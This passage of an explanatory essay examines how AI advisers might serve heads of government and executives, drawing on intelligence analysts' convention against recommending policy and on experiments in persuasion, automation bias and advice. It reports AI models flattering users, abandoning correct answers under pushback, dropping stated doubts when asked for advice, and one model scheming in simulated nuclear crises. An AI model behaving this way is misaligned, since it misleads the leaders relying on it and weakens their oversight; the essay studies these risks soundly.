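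People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who said they knew the topic were more likely to believe false headlines that came with false explanations. People believed false headlines less when the explanation didn't logically support the label. Every explanation came with a verdict, so the experiment can't show how the explanations would have worked alone. The researchers' answer key for the trivia items also contains at least one mistake. It marks the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and marks an explanation that correctly says the box is bright orange as deceptive. The results for headlines don't depend on the trivia items.

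### Advisers who argue opposite sides

One way to limit slant is to have two AIs argue for different answers. If the AI that favours a biopsy leaves out the patient's recent lung infection, the one that favours waiting has a reason to mention it. The doctor doesn't have to know all the facts beforehand, because each AI looks for what the other has omitted. This works less well if both leave out the same thing. Both might fail to mention a third option, such as a different kind of scan, and two copies of the same model may have the same gaps in knowledge.

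Debate also works better if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found little sign that it is. Participants answered hard two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The AI was more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if participants were already very confident in their own answer.

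The researchers also tested whether people learned to distrust a bad adviser. The AI was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. The table shows how often it persuaded each group in the fifth.

| | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
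| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people didn't become more sceptical of an AI that had misled them four times. The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students had answered only 47% correctly, so participants had little knowledge to test the AI's arguments against. Experts might do better in their own field, but someone who knows far less than the adviser is in much the same position as these participants.

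Another problem is that one debater may be more persuasive than the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose their issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

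AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. A debate between advisers should therefore probably give both sides the same limits on length and time, or the better-equipped side could win by saying more. However, each participant in these studies heard from only one persuader at a time, so the studies tested conditions that debate relies on, not debate itself.

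Assigning AIs to opposite sides can also make a clear case look close. If 95% of the evidence favours waiting, an AI that must argue for a biopsy will still make the strongest argument it can. A doctor who gives both arguments equal weight would be worse off than one who saw an unslanted summary.

### Evidence on request and second sources

Letting readers ask for evidence gives the adviser less control over which evidence they see. As with Miller's proposal, this works best for readers who already know what to ask. But asking through a chatbot may increase the adviser's influence. In the 2025 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later. The study tested deliberate persuasion, and an aid that only looked up documents on request would have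 less opportunity to persuade.

An organisation could require an aid to quote facts word for word and list them in a set order, which could remove some of the slant that Giannouris and colleagues found. The choice of facts could still influence the reader's judgment, but the aid could no longer play down a drawback through wording or position.

Kamenica and Gentzkow note that when the prosecutor's evidence leaves the judge exactly at the 50% threshold, even a little extra information improves the judge's decisions. A weak second source can therefore help, such as a witness who is right about 60% of defendants and whose errors are unrelated to the prosecutor's evidence.

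| | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No witness | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Witness, same investigation | 30 | 12 | 76 |
| Witness, prosecutor adapts | 50 | 20 | 80 |

If the prosecutor doesn't change the investigation, the judge convicts only when the witness agrees with it. A prosecutor who expects the witness chooses a more reliable investigation, which incriminates only 20 innocent people. An incriminated defendant is then 60% likely to be guilty before the witness testifies, and still 50% likely if the witness disagrees, so the judge convicts either way. The judge makes better decisions because the prosecutor had to produce stronger evidence, even though the witness never changes a verdict.

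A second AI that draws on the same documents may help less, because it may repeat the first one's omissions.

### Whether an open recommendation is easier to challenge

An open recommendation gives the reader a specific claim to dispute. A doctor who reads "order a biopsy" can ask for the best argument for waiting, get a colleague's opinion and later check whether the advice was right. A summary that puts a lesion's irregular edge first and mentions the patient's youth in passing can favour a biopsy without recommending one, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the slant. Intelligence analysts can likewise favour a policy through the facts they select.

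Slant is also hard to see in a single document. Giannouris and colleagues detected it by comparing each summary with a neutral one that the same model had written from the same facts, but readers normally have only one version. The researchers note that a model with an institutional goal could pursue it by recommending something openly while still presenting the evidence fairly.

Giving a recommendation doesn't guarantee that the evidence offered with it is fair. An adviser that has named an option may select facts that support it, which is Miller's objection to ordinary explanations. Recommendations can also influence people beyond the information they contain, as the Kentucky bail decisions suggest. And people in the experiment by Danry and colleagues believed false labels even though the labels were shown openly.

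None of these experiments compared how often people challenge an open recommendation with how often they notice a slanted summary. The argument for showing the recommendation is strongest when the adviser already favours an option, because withholding it hides the preference without removing its effect on the evidence. Having one system compile the evidence under fixed rules and another make the recommendation would address both problems, because readers could compare the recommendation with evidence that nobody had selected to support it.

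## Intelligence analysts, who inform but are not meant to recommend

The United States already tries to separate the people who assess evidence for a president from the people who recommend what to do. Intelligence analysts might estimate whether a foreign government is building a nuclear weapon and how it would respond to sanctions. Diplomats, military officers and White House staff then argue over whether to impose sanctions. The intelligence agencies say publicly that they make no policy recommendations. They have argued about this separation since the 1940s, so they have some experience of what happens when advisers to very powerful people withhold their recommendations.

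### What the directive forbids and permits

The main written rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the directive, assessments must not be "distorted by, nor shaped for, advocacy" of a policy viewpoint, and a preference for one policy must not influence analysts' judgments. The directive does not ban recommendations themselves. That ban comes from convention and from how the agencies describe their role.

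The directive requires analysts to put their main conclusion first, consider other explanations, and address the implications of their findings, including "factors affecting opportunities for action". They should not avoid a difficult judgment to reduce the risk of being wrong. Because the directive allows predictions but not recommendations, an analyst in the biopsy example could report a 30% chance of cancer and the likely results of operating or waiting, but could not advise the biopsy. This is much less strict than Miller's proposal, in which the aid would almost never give its own conclusion.

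Analysts who express a likelihood must use a fixed set of terms.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, criticised an earlier scale of this kind, which had seven terms but no numbers. A "remote" risk of nuclear attack could mean one in ten or one in a million, and a president might respond very differently to each. The numbers in the 2015 directive mean that "remote" can no longer be read as one in ten, but the scale still has no term for risks far below 1%.

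### Kent's case for distance and Kendall's reply

The argument for separation comes from Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had led wartime research for US intelligence and later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates. He set it out in his 1949 book, *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, by the CIA veteran Jack Davis, quotes the book and a hostile review of it by Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly led a team of Latin America analysts.

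Kent wanted analysts to supply expert knowledge of foreign countries, and wanted officials who understood American politics to use it to make policy. If officials asked, analysts could "analyze alternative courses without indicating choice". Kent worried most about pressure from above. Officials with their own analysts might waste them on trivial questions or pull them into running operations, but good management could partly prevent that. Kent thought the only remedy for analysts' tendency to bend their findings to a boss's wishes and fears was to give them a different boss. Kent also conceded that analysts were in more danger of being too far from policymakers than too close, and urged them to keep seeking guidance on what officials needed to know.

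Kendall thought this made analysts too passive. In Kendall's view, Kent treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts only had to read out. Kendall preferred to ask what the United States could change. He thought a prediction that Charles de Gaulle would take power in France in six months was less useful than a list of the factors that would decide whether he did, and how outsiders could influence each one. Kendall also complained that intelligence reports never considered alternatives to current US policy, because those counted as domestic matters.

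Kendall's last point shows a problem with Kent's position. Suppose a foreign government has a 20% chance of holding elections if the US does nothing, and a 50% chance if it imposes sanctions. An analyst who reports a single figure has to assume one policy or the other, and readers can't see that assumption if the report leaves out US policy.

A retelling in War on the Rocks presents the postwar argument about intelligence as a contest between Kent and Kendall. Davis found too little evidence that the two ever had such a debate, and doubts that many people shared Kendall's view. But practice later moved partly in Kendall's direction. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, remarked that its analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. He wanted every assessment to spell out what its findings meant for US policy. Many analysts resisted, and some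 cited Kent in their defence.

### Opportunity analysis

Davis recommends "opportunities-oriented analysis", a later version of Kendall's idea. The analyst takes the policymaker's goal as given and identifies what the United States could influence to reach it, without choosing among the possibilities. Davis argues that busy officials need material they can act on, and that describing their problems only irritates them.

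Whether setting out options differs from recommending one depends on the case. Suppose a president wants a foreign government to free a jailed journalist, and an analyst gives the president three options.

| Option | Chance of release within six months | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet talks | 30% | None obvious |
| Sanctions | 45% | Higher prices at home |
| Prisoner exchange | 80% | Encourages more arrests |

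This table leaves the president a real choice. A president who cares most about this journalist would agree to the exchange, while one who worries about future arrests might prefer talks. But if quiet talks also had an 80% chance of success, they would be at least as good as the other options in every respect, and the table would amount to a recommendation. The analyst can also steer the president by leaving options off the list, such as doing nothing.

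Kent's rule would allow the same table if the president had asked for it. But an opportunity analyst produces it without being asked, and so decides which options the president sees. An analyst who accepts the president's goal and looks only for ways to achieve it also has little occasion to point out when that goal is based on a mistake.

### Reasons for the rule and objections to it

Kent's argument about objectivity applies to analysts' own preferences as well as those of their bosses. Someone who has recommended a policy has a reason to interpret later evidence as supporting it, much as the mock jurors described earlier interpreted evidence in favour of the side they were leaning towards.

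Another reason is democratic responsibility, since voters can't remove an analyst as they can a president who makes a bad choice. In the 1940s, critics feared that a central intelligence agency would become powerful enough to threaten democracy, and Davis notes that its supporters had a motive to play down its influence on policy. Kendall used the same principle to argue for closer involvement. Because elected leaders are responsible for decisions about a world they know mostly through other people's reports, he wanted analysts to address them directly instead of serving planners in the bureaucracy.

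Kent later added the practical reason of keeping analysts' access. Analysts who try too hard to influence policy may come to seem "just another policy voice, and an unwanted one at that". Taking no side also lets analysts serve officials who disagree with each other, and Davis adds that their independence helps them keep the trust of Congress.

Staying out of policy hasn't guaranteed analysts access to policymakers, however. According to Davis, President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had little regard for the CIA's analysts, and officials bypassed intelligence judgments more often in the 1970s. Many analysts at the time thought the quality of their work would win attention by itself. Gates made his changes in response to the complaint that analysts' reports were of little use.

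The rule may also encourage disguised advocacy. An analyst who thinks a raid is too risky, but can't say so, might report a 50% chance that the target is there instead of 70%. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that such caution belongs in the decision-maker's weighing of outcomes, not in the estimate. If the president is also cautious, the same worry counts twice. A false number is also harder to challenge than an open objection to the raid.

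Leaders can also choose the evidence they like. Kent warned officials against ignoring analysis that contradicted their intuition, but analysts could not stop them. Directive 203 requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies, which conveys the uncertainty honestly but also lets a leader cite whichever agency agrees with them. This selective use of evidence is a weak argument for having analysts make recommendations, because leaders can ignore an unwelcome recommendation just as easily.

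Most of the evidence on how these effects balance comes from insiders' recollections. Even Davis, who spent years in the CIA, thought that only a book-length history could establish which arrangements had worked.

### The Iraq estimate of 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. The estimate did not recommend war. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no chemical or biological weapons stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

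Directive 203 did not exist yet, but the convention against recommending policy did, and it did not prevent the error. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argues that the flawed assessments came from an assumption that Saddam Hussein would plausibly pursue such weapons. A strong assumption can survive a lot of contrary evidence. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and then inspectors find nothing. If that result is half as likely when weapons exist as when they don't, the analyst's estimate should fall only to 82%. An analyst who started at 50% should fall to 33%.

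Neither analyst has recommended anything, so a rule against recommendations can't correct the mistake. Other parts of the directive address it more directly by requiring analysts to state the assumptions their argument depends on, assess alternative explanations, and say what evidence would change their minds. ODNI first issued these standards in 2007, after a 2004 law called for them.

The estimate also had political force, even without a recommendation. The White House's public case for war rested largely on Iraq's weapons, so a finding that the weapons existed supported the invasion. A prediction can work almost like a recommendation when the reader has already decided what should follow from it, as with a high risk score in medicine.

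### The probabilities before the bin Laden raid

In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a March meeting at which Obama's advisers gave very different estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there. The CIA team leader put it as high as 95%, most people said about 80%, and Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. A "red team" told to argue against the evidence gave the lowest estimate, 30% or 40% depending on the account. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about 50%.

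That figure is hard to justify from the estimates he heard.

| Way of combining the estimates | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Obama's conclusion | 50% |
| Average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% | 69% |
| The same average without the red team | 78% |

Friedman and Zeckhauser calculate the 69% and argue that the red team's figure deserved less weight because its task was to be sceptical. Even 69% may be too low, since it counts the 80% estimate only once, although most people in the room held it. Friedman told the public radio station WUSF (2014) that by calling the odds a coin flip, Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

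Averaging makes sense here because, as Morell said, the advisers were all looking at the same intelligence. Averaging would be wrong if each had separate evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by putting the chance of war at 5%. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Someone who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either analyst. If the two facts are independent signs of war, the weight-of-evidence method described earlier gives 84%, while averaging gives only 35%.

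Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts combine their views into one probability before they brief the president, because they can judge each other's credibility better than he can. This would have spared Obama some confusion. It would also have given the analysts more influence, since he would have heard only a single figure, such as "70%", and not learned that the team leader was nearly certain and Morell was not.

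They also want analysts to say how far the estimate might move if the president waits. They give three hypothetical situations in which the chance is 70% today. The last column assumes the president would order the raid at 50% or more.

| What analysts might believe in a month | Chance that waiting would call off the raid |
|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 0% |
| 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (20%) or 0% (5%) | 5% |
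| 70% (a 50% chance), 100% (35%) or 0% (15%) | 15% |

Waiting is pointless in the first situation and most useful in the last, but a month's delay might let bin Laden discover the surveillance and escape. The analysts can supply these figures without advising the president whether to act or wait. This is probably the best example of how much an adviser can help without recommending a decision.

Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. That outcome doesn't show that 50% was a good estimate or that the briefing went well. The confusion made no difference if Obama thought the raid worthwhile at anything above 40%, but it could have stopped the raid if his threshold had been 60%.

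### Official rules on AI in intelligence analysis

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies the analysts' standards to AI indirectly. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its recommendations and findings. Agencies must tell the recipients of data when AI produced or substantially influenced it, unless security or operational reasons prevent this. Where relevant, the design of an AI system must allow staff to follow Directive 203. An AI may therefore make recommendations to an analyst, who must still keep policy advocacy out of the finished report. It is less clear what would apply if the AI briefed a policymaker directly.

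The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) required agencies to warn readers when an analysis was based solely on AI output. It also required extra safeguards, including steps to reduce overreliance, when AI alone produced a finished intelligence analysis. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the memorandum behind that framework "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The new memorandum ordered a replacement policy within 90 days and told agencies to update their rules. It holds agency heads accountable for lawful use and bars AI that embeds ideological bias, but it has no rule on whether an AI may recommend a policy.

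### How far analysts resemble AI advisers

Analysts and AI advisers have some of the same weaknesses. Both may know far more than the leader they serve, who can't check most of the evidence, and both can steer the leader by choosing which facts to present. Both can also tell powerful people what they want to hear, which Kent blamed on closeness to the boss. AI models did something similar in two of the experiments described earlier. GPT-4 tended to repeat doctors' diagnoses once it had seen them, and ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed most people's plans for a donation. Kent's reasoning suggests having an AI make its estimate before it learns which policy the leader prefers.

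The comparison is weakest on the division of labour. Analysts can leave out recommendations because the president has other advisers to make them. If a mayor or the head of a small company has only an AI for advice, forbidding it to recommend may leave them with no recommendations at all. And if one AI system supplies both the intelligence estimate and the policy advice, giving the two jobs different names won't make them independent.

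Intelligence and policymaking are not completely separate among humans either. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, will also lead White House discussions of technology and economic policy. The June memorandum makes his office responsible for collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI. One official will therefore oversee intelligence on a subject and help make policy on it, the kind of closeness that worried Kent.

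Analysts also risk their careers and reputations, which gives them a reason to be careful but also gives leaders a way to pressure them. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that US intelligence staff are learning from firings and revoked security clearances to stay silent. An AI has no job to lose, so nobody can intimidate it in this way. But whoever controls it can change its instructions, and unlike a dismissed analyst, it can't complain to an ombudsman or a newspaper.

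A leader can question both an analyst and an AI. When Morell gave his low estimate, he could explain that the mistake over Iraq had made him wary of partial information. An AI can also explain its answer, but its explanation may not match how it produced the answer. Its replies can also be persuasive in themselves, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

Disagreement is easier to see among people than among copies of one AI model. The estimates in 2011 ranged from 30% to 95%, partly because the advisers had different experience, and the range showed Obama that the evidence was open to interpretation. Several copies of one model might all estimate 70%, which would look like agreement but add little information.

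An AI's accuracy should be easier to measure than an analyst's, though. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that agencies struggle to rate their analysts, who seldom state probabilities in a form that can be scored. An AI could give exact probabilities on thousands of questions and build a record within months. That record would be most useful for frequent events, such as elections and border clashes, and less useful for a decision like the bin Laden raid, which has few close precedents.

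## What the results suggest for AI advisers to heads of government and chief executives

An AI's obedience offers little safety if its advice determines the orders it receives. For example, a president might ask an AI whether to impose sanctions, accept its answer and then order it to draft the decree. The AI would be obeying an order that came from its own advice.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) treats a politician who uses a language model as the principal and the model as the agent. The model has information that the politician lacks and may be biased by its training, and the politician must choose among competing models without knowing which is best. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude managed escalation carefully, GPT tended towards optimism and Gemini schemed. A leader's orders might therefore depend on which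 company's model the office had bought.

One possible remedy is advice that improves the principal's own judgment, so that they can recognise bad advice. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) comes close to proposing this for policymakers. It calls for uses that "enhance rather than erode their expertise", and advises policymakers to keep the ability to work without a model and to check its output against original sources. The principles address errors and dependence in general, but not the risk that an obedient AI shapes its own orders through the advice it gives.

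### Executives and entrepreneurs

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment from Harvard Business Review in which more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month later. Some then discussed the stock in small groups. Others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

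| | ChatGPT | Peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | +$5.11 | −$2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Use of decimals, a sign of overconfidence | More frequent | Less frequent |

The experiment used a human-first design, yet the advice still made the forecasts worse, so recording a first view does not guarantee protection against bad advice. But the ChatGPT group also worked alone, so the other group's discussion may explain some of the difference between them. The experiment used only one stock, and a sharp rise in its price would have favoured the more optimistic group. The version of ChatGPT used also lacked current market data.

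The optimism was probably not a fluke. According to Princeton's (2026) notes on a talk by the finance scholar Clifton Green, language models forecast average stock returns of about 2% a month, when the actual average was 1.12%. Asking people how likely various returns are, instead of asking for a single figure, makes them less optimistic, but it did not help the models.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, some of whom could get business advice from an assistant based on GPT-4. The published version reports no significant average effect on revenue and profit, but entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

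The stronger and weaker entrepreneurs seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on. This supports the idea that the judgment of the person being advised matters, though the experiment did not test whether another form of advice would have helped the weaker entrepreneurs. Success in one field doesn't guarantee good judgment in another, so chief executives may not choose advice well even if they seem more like the stronger entrepreneurs. A president who is good at winning elections, for example, may be bad at choosing between two pieces of advice on banking.

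### Security decisions

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested national security decisions in nine countries, but its 9,000 participants were members of the public. They had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

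| Knowledge of and experience with AI | Estimated chance of switching after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Level with the most switching | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. If so, a leader with a few briefings on AI could be more easily swayed than one with none. But switching was often the right choice, so these figures measure the AI's influence rather than overreliance. The researchers also note that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, not White House officials.

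Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the AI had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. The public barely responded to this difference.

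The researchers think military training may explain the cadets' results, but they can't show that it does. The cadets took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar, and had scored much higher during practice (77% correct against 52%). The estimates adjust for practice scores, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers, and they seem to have included trials where the advice matched the person's first answer. The experiment should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, since 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and four of the nine conditions included AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it can't have excluded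 many trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed.

Evidence on senior officers is limited to what they say about AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems used in a major war. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when it was highly precise and left humans some control. These answers don't show whether the officers would notice bad advice from an AI.

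Commanders already use such systems. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war against Iran. The system brought senior commanders information within minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them. Getting information sooner could give commanders more time to think, or it could simply lead them to decide faster.

### How leaders differ from the people in experiments

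Leaders usually have little time. According to Communications of the ACM, a study by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found that people relied more on AI when they were short of time or knew little about the subject. A president with ten minutes to consider an unfamiliar country is in both situations, which probably makes an immediate recommendation riskier. But people under pressure can also reject good advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988 and shot it down.

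Many of a leader's decisions are rare and impossible to repeat, so they provide little evidence of when to trust the AI. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) found that language models systematically failed on policy cases with counter-intuitive results, where careful analysis is most valuable. These failures make a second opinion more important, but withholding the AI's opinion could still waste good advice. According to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, an AI earned an A-minus in a mock oral examination in February 2026, with questions on allied strategy and military culture. The examiners graded its arguments but could not test whether its strategies would have worked.

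Some decisions have no answer that everyone would call right. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes strategic decisions as the most valuable and most demanding setting for work with AI, because they involve more ambiguity and subjective trade-offs. A recommendation on sanctions, for example, depends on a judgment about how many jobs at home are worth losing to help another country. This is a reason to show evidence and predictions separately from the recommendation, so that the leader can distinguish factual claims from value judgments.

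Staff can change what the leader sees. They might catch an AI's mistake, but they might also reduce two pages of balanced evidence to "the AI favours sanctions", so that the leader receives a recommendation from an AI meant to provide only evidence. A leader's office would therefore need rules for how staff pass on the AI's output, as well as for what the AI displays.

Public blame could push a leader to follow an AI's recommendation or to reject it. The Kentucky bail decisions suggest that a recommendation can change decisions by shifting blame, and a president might follow an AI to avoid explaining why she ignored it. But Lushenko suggests that leaders who adopt an AI's recommendations and then lose a war could face censure or removal. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the recommendation becomes public and how much voters trust the AI. An AI that presents evidence without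 a recommendation gives critics less to compare with the leader's decision.

Leaders may also be unusually confident. Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof (2025), in *Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers*, surveyed 2,404 people and found that entrepreneurs and managers were more optimistic on average than employees. Optimism about the future isn't the same as confidence in one's own answers, but past success may make leaders less likely to follow advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Like the confident pathologists described earlier, a confident leader may be harder to mislead but more likely to reject good advice.

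Leaders can switch off a design that annoys them. A hospital can require its doctors to fill in a box before they see the AI's answer, but few people can require this of a president. An analysis led by Louise David and cited in Communications of the ACM covered more than 100 studies and found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. Cognitive forcing for leaders would probably have to be short, and staff might have to do most of the extra work.

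### Advisers that flatter or leave out doubts

A leader who can choose an adviser may choose a sycophantic one, meaning one that tells them what they want to hear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which AI models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. It also cites research in which people who talked with agreeable models became more certain and more extreme in their attitudes, but rated the sycophantic responses as higher in quality. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people trusted the competence and integrity of a sycophantic model more.

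Sycophancy may harm decisions less than these findings suggest. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary model was measurably sycophantic. Consulting it still improved people's accuracy on questions with a right answer, brought their choices closer together and made them more confident. A more sycophantic version brought their choices together less. The researchers found little evidence that users' preferences or competition between companies would make the problem worse, but they warn that sycophancy could do more harm on questions tied to people's identities. One such question may be whether to impose sanctions on a country that the president has campaigned against.

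An AI can also please a leader by leaving out doubts that would complicate a plan. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six cases about companies' use of AI. In each case, two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. Okumura counted how often the models declined to draw a causal conclusion and gave their reasons.

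| Request | Responses that kept this caution, by model |
|---|---|
| Assess the data academically | 92–100% |
| Give practical advice | 7–18% |
| Reconsider the advice in terms of cause and effect | 71–100% |

When asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, the models kept the caution in only one of 200 responses. They could identify the problem, but asking for advice made them leave it out. If the same happens in foreign policy, a president who asks "What should I do?" may hear that past sanctions preceded concessions, but not that the concessions might have happened anyway. Okumura suggests having one AI make proposals and another check their causal claims.

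### A decision on sanctions within a day

Suppose a foreign army has seized a port in a neighbouring country. Several governments will announce sanctions tomorrow, and a president must decide by then whether to join them. An AI estimates that the army has a 45% chance of withdrawing within six months if she joins and a 20% chance if she doesn't. She thinks joining is worth the cost to her country if it raises that chance by at least 15 percentage points, so the AI recommends joining.

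Suppose an AI adviser has found that a foreign government under sanctions is almost out of currency reserves, a fact the president's staff have missed. The president has just learned in a private call that a major ally is about to withdraw from the sanctions, but the AI doesn't have this information. A good arrangement would bring both facts into the decision.

| Arrangement | Before the president decides | After she decides |
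|---|---|---|
| Immediate recommendation | She sees the AI's recommendation and reasons | |
| Recommendation after a first view | She records her view, then sees the recommendation and reasons | Staff can check whether the advice changed her mind |
| Evidence only | She sees facts for and against joining | |
| Evidence with a lodged recommendation | She sees facts for and against joining | Reviewers open the AI's stored recommendation |

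None of the experiments described so far compared these arrangements for a head of government, so what follows is inference.

Giving the president a recommendation immediately is the fastest option and informs her about the reserves. But if she is tired and the reasons sound convincing, she may not ask whether the AI knew about the ally. Okumura's results suggest that if she asks for the evidence and the recommendation together, the evidence may come with fewer stated doubts.

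Recording a first view would take perhaps ten minutes. The president might write that she would stay out because the ally is withdrawing. If the AI recommends joining, the disagreement gives her a reason to ask whether the AI took the ally's withdrawal into account. The AI should complete its recommendation without seeing her view. The main risk is that, having made up her mind, she will dismiss the news about the reserves. An aide could reduce this risk by listing the facts that only one of them had considered, so that she responds to those facts rather than to a verdict she dislikes.

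If the screen shows only the evidence, the leader learns about the reserves without seeing a recommendation she might defer to. But she loses advice that might have been right, and she has to read and weigh the evidence herself. A hurried aide may also summarise it in one line. If the screen includes the estimates of 45% and 20% as well, she can see that the difference is larger than 15 points, so leaving out the recommendation to "join" changes little.

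A lodged recommendation has the same advantages and disadvantages on the day, but reviewers could later check whether the AI had selected evidence to suit the option it favoured. They could also compare its prediction with what happened, though only for the option she chose. If she stayed out, nobody will know whether joining would have made the army withdraw. The recommendation could embarrass her if it became public after a bad outcome, which gives her a reason not to lodge one.

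Such reviews would take a long time to show whether the AI has better judgment than the president. Suppose reviewers could always tell whose choice was better, and the AI's was better in seven of ten disagreements. An AI no better than the president would do at least that well by luck 17% of the time. It would make the better choice in at least 21 of 30 disagreements only about 2% of the time, but few presidents would face 30 comparable disagreements in a term.

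For this decision, having the president record a first view seems the best of the four arrangements. It uses what both she and the AI know while there is still time to act, and it takes only a few minutes. This assumes she will take any disagreement seriously. Even then, the Nvidia forecasts show that people can abandon a first view for worse advice. If she tends to adopt whatever the AI recommends, evidence with a lodged recommendation would be safer.

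When a chief executive sets prices for hundreds of products, by contrast, the company can measure how often the AI is right. Where the AI is accurate enough, the company can show its recommendation immediately, as in the earlier break-even example. The same executive deciding whether to buy a rival has no such record of the AI's accuracy, and is closer to the president's position.
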